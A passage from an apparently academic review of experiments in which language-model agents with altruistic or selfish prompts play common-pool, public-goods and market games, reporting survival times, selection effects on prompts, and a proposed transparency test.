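Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, asked how long groups of altruistic agents, selfish agents or a mix of both can sustain a shared fish stock. Each agent received a short starting belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" for altruists. Agents chose how hard to fish, needed a fixed amount of food each round and could punish others at a loss to themselves. They saw how well some of their peers were doing and voted on a shared norm. Nobody told them how their actions translated into payoffs.

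A run ended when the stock collapsed, an agent starved, or 50 rounds had passed. Gupta and colleagues tested seven models, ten times in each condition, with a stock that regrew either slowly or quickly.

When the fish stock regrew slowly, altruistic groups lasted longer than selfish ones if they ran on one of the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4o). Groups on the smaller models collapsed early whatever their starting beliefs. When the stock regrew quickly, smaller models often lasted longer with selfish beliefs, because altruistic agents sometimes caught too little and starved. Restraint doesn't help the other agents in this case, since the fish would have been replaced anyway.

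When the fish stock regrew quickly, the choice of model accounted for 28 percent of the variation in survival time, while the mix of altruistic and selfish agents accounted for 2 percent. Groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often survived to the 50-round limit, even when they started out selfish, because they kept adjusting how much they fished.

Gupta and colleagues also tested three of the models with parts of the system removed. Groups lasted an average of 16 rounds when agents could neither learn from their peers nor vote on a norm, 18 rounds with learning alone and 27 with voting alone. Groups that started selfish and could vote but not learn from peers lasted 38 rounds. Learning from successful peers could shorten the time a group lasted because agents imitated those who had caught the most in the short run.

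The language-model agents read about their peers' results and decided for themselves what to change, rather than copying each other's strategies directly. The experiment measured how long the group survived, not whether altruists earned more than selfish agents in the same group. It therefore tests whether altruists help their group, but not whether they can resist invasion.

### Selection without a stated goal

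The agents in these experiments knew they were playing with or against others. In the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues, described in the previous section, agents received no feedback and did not know they could go bankrupt. Any change in that population came from which prompts survived and how the model reworded them.

In the market with fines for wrong answers, an agent had to get 80 percent of its answers right to break even. The average agent lost 215 units in the first round and gained 70 in the last (own calculation). The average answer grew from 312 to 443 tokens, and prompts came to include instructions such as "Double-check your calculations".

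In the market that charged for each token, average output length fell from 309 to 160 tokens. An agent had to write fewer than 100 tokens to make a profit, so the average agent was still losing money at the end. Surviving prompts instructed agents to answer without showing any reasoning, and one began "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from the same founding prompt. This never happened when Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random.

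Across 1,751 agents, those that wrote more were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82. The agents never interacted with each other, so the experiment does not show whether selection for short answers would also remove a conditional altruist's check on its partner.

### Prompts, models and imitation rules

In these experiments, concern for others comes from a word in the prompt rather than from an altruism weight set by a theorist, and the word's effect depends on the model and the game. Willis and colleagues checked whether each of their eight words produced strategies similar to those from the other words for the same attitude. All did, except that in the common pool game "collective" produced strategies closer to the selfish ones than to the other prosocial ones, for all three models.

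The choice of model can matter more than the instruction. In the common pool game with groups of four, 84 percent of assistants ended up on Gemini, and these were split almost evenly between collective and selfish instructions. Users copied Gemini, which managed the stock well in small groups under either instruction. It did badly in larger groups, where even all-collective groups of 64 reached only about half of the attainable range.

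The results also depend on how strongly payoffs influence copying. In the main experiment by Willis and colleagues, a user copies a peer 52 percent of the time if the peer's payoff is higher by a tenth of the possible range, and 48 percent of the time if it is lower by a tenth (own arithmetic). Users therefore copy almost at random, and selection works only because it continues for 2,000 generations. The table gives the collective share when payoffs influence copying a quarter as strongly as in the main experiment, equally strongly, and four times as strongly.

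| Game and group size | Weak selection | Main experiment | Strong selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 53% | 40% | 18% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 26% | 18% | 24% |
| Common pool, 4 | 61% | 56% | 12% |
| Public goods, 64 | 23% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 24% | 9% | 3% |
| Common pool, 64 | 36% | 19% | 6% |

Some collective assistants remain in large groups largely because of random changes and users' weak response to payoffs. Selection does not favour them, so the 9 to 19 percent that remained in the main experiment are not evidence that altruists and selfish agents can coexist in large groups.

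In small groups, strong selection removed most collective assistants from the common pool game, but welfare rose to 94 percent. Gemini with selfish instructions made up 87 percent of the population and kept the stock healthy. An evaluator who measured only welfare would therefore not notice that the prosocial agents had almost disappeared.

The users simulated by Willis and colleagues care only about payoff, whereas real users would also be influenced by other things, such as brand loyalty and the effort of switching. The simulated assistants cannot communicate or revise their strategies during a game. Willis and colleagues suggest testing whether training models for prosocial outcomes, or instructing them by default to consider collective welfare, would change which setups spread.

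### Visible objectives under selection

No published experiment appears to have varied whether language-model agents can see each other's prompts or objectives during selection. In the experiments above, agents could see at most their partners' past actions or reputations. The claim that transparency would protect altruistic agents therefore rests on theory and on simulations with hand-written programs, such as those of Duclaux and colleagues.

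In the closest experiment, by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, agents could read the programs their opponents had written. Every agent had this access, so the experiment did not compare them with agents that could not read the code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite a study in which transparent agents trained by reinforcement learning did not learn to cooperate.

The public goods game of Willis and colleagues would suit the missing test, because the theory makes a clear prediction there (own arithmetic). If every agent can see the others' instructions, and altruists contribute only when everyone in their group is an altruist, a selfish agent always earns 1 per round. An altruist earns 2 in an all-altruist group and 1 otherwise, so altruists never earn less than selfish agents. The table gives the altruists' average lead.

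| Altruists in the population | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.13 | almost 0 |
| 90% | 0.73 | 0.001 |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.53 |

In groups of four, visible instructions should let altruists spread from a wide range of starting shares. In groups of 64, altruists would avoid exploitation but rarely cooperate, because nearly every group would contain a selfish agent until altruists made up almost the whole population. Seeing each other's objectives would do little good in large groups unless agents could also keep selfish members out or deny them a share of what the others produce.
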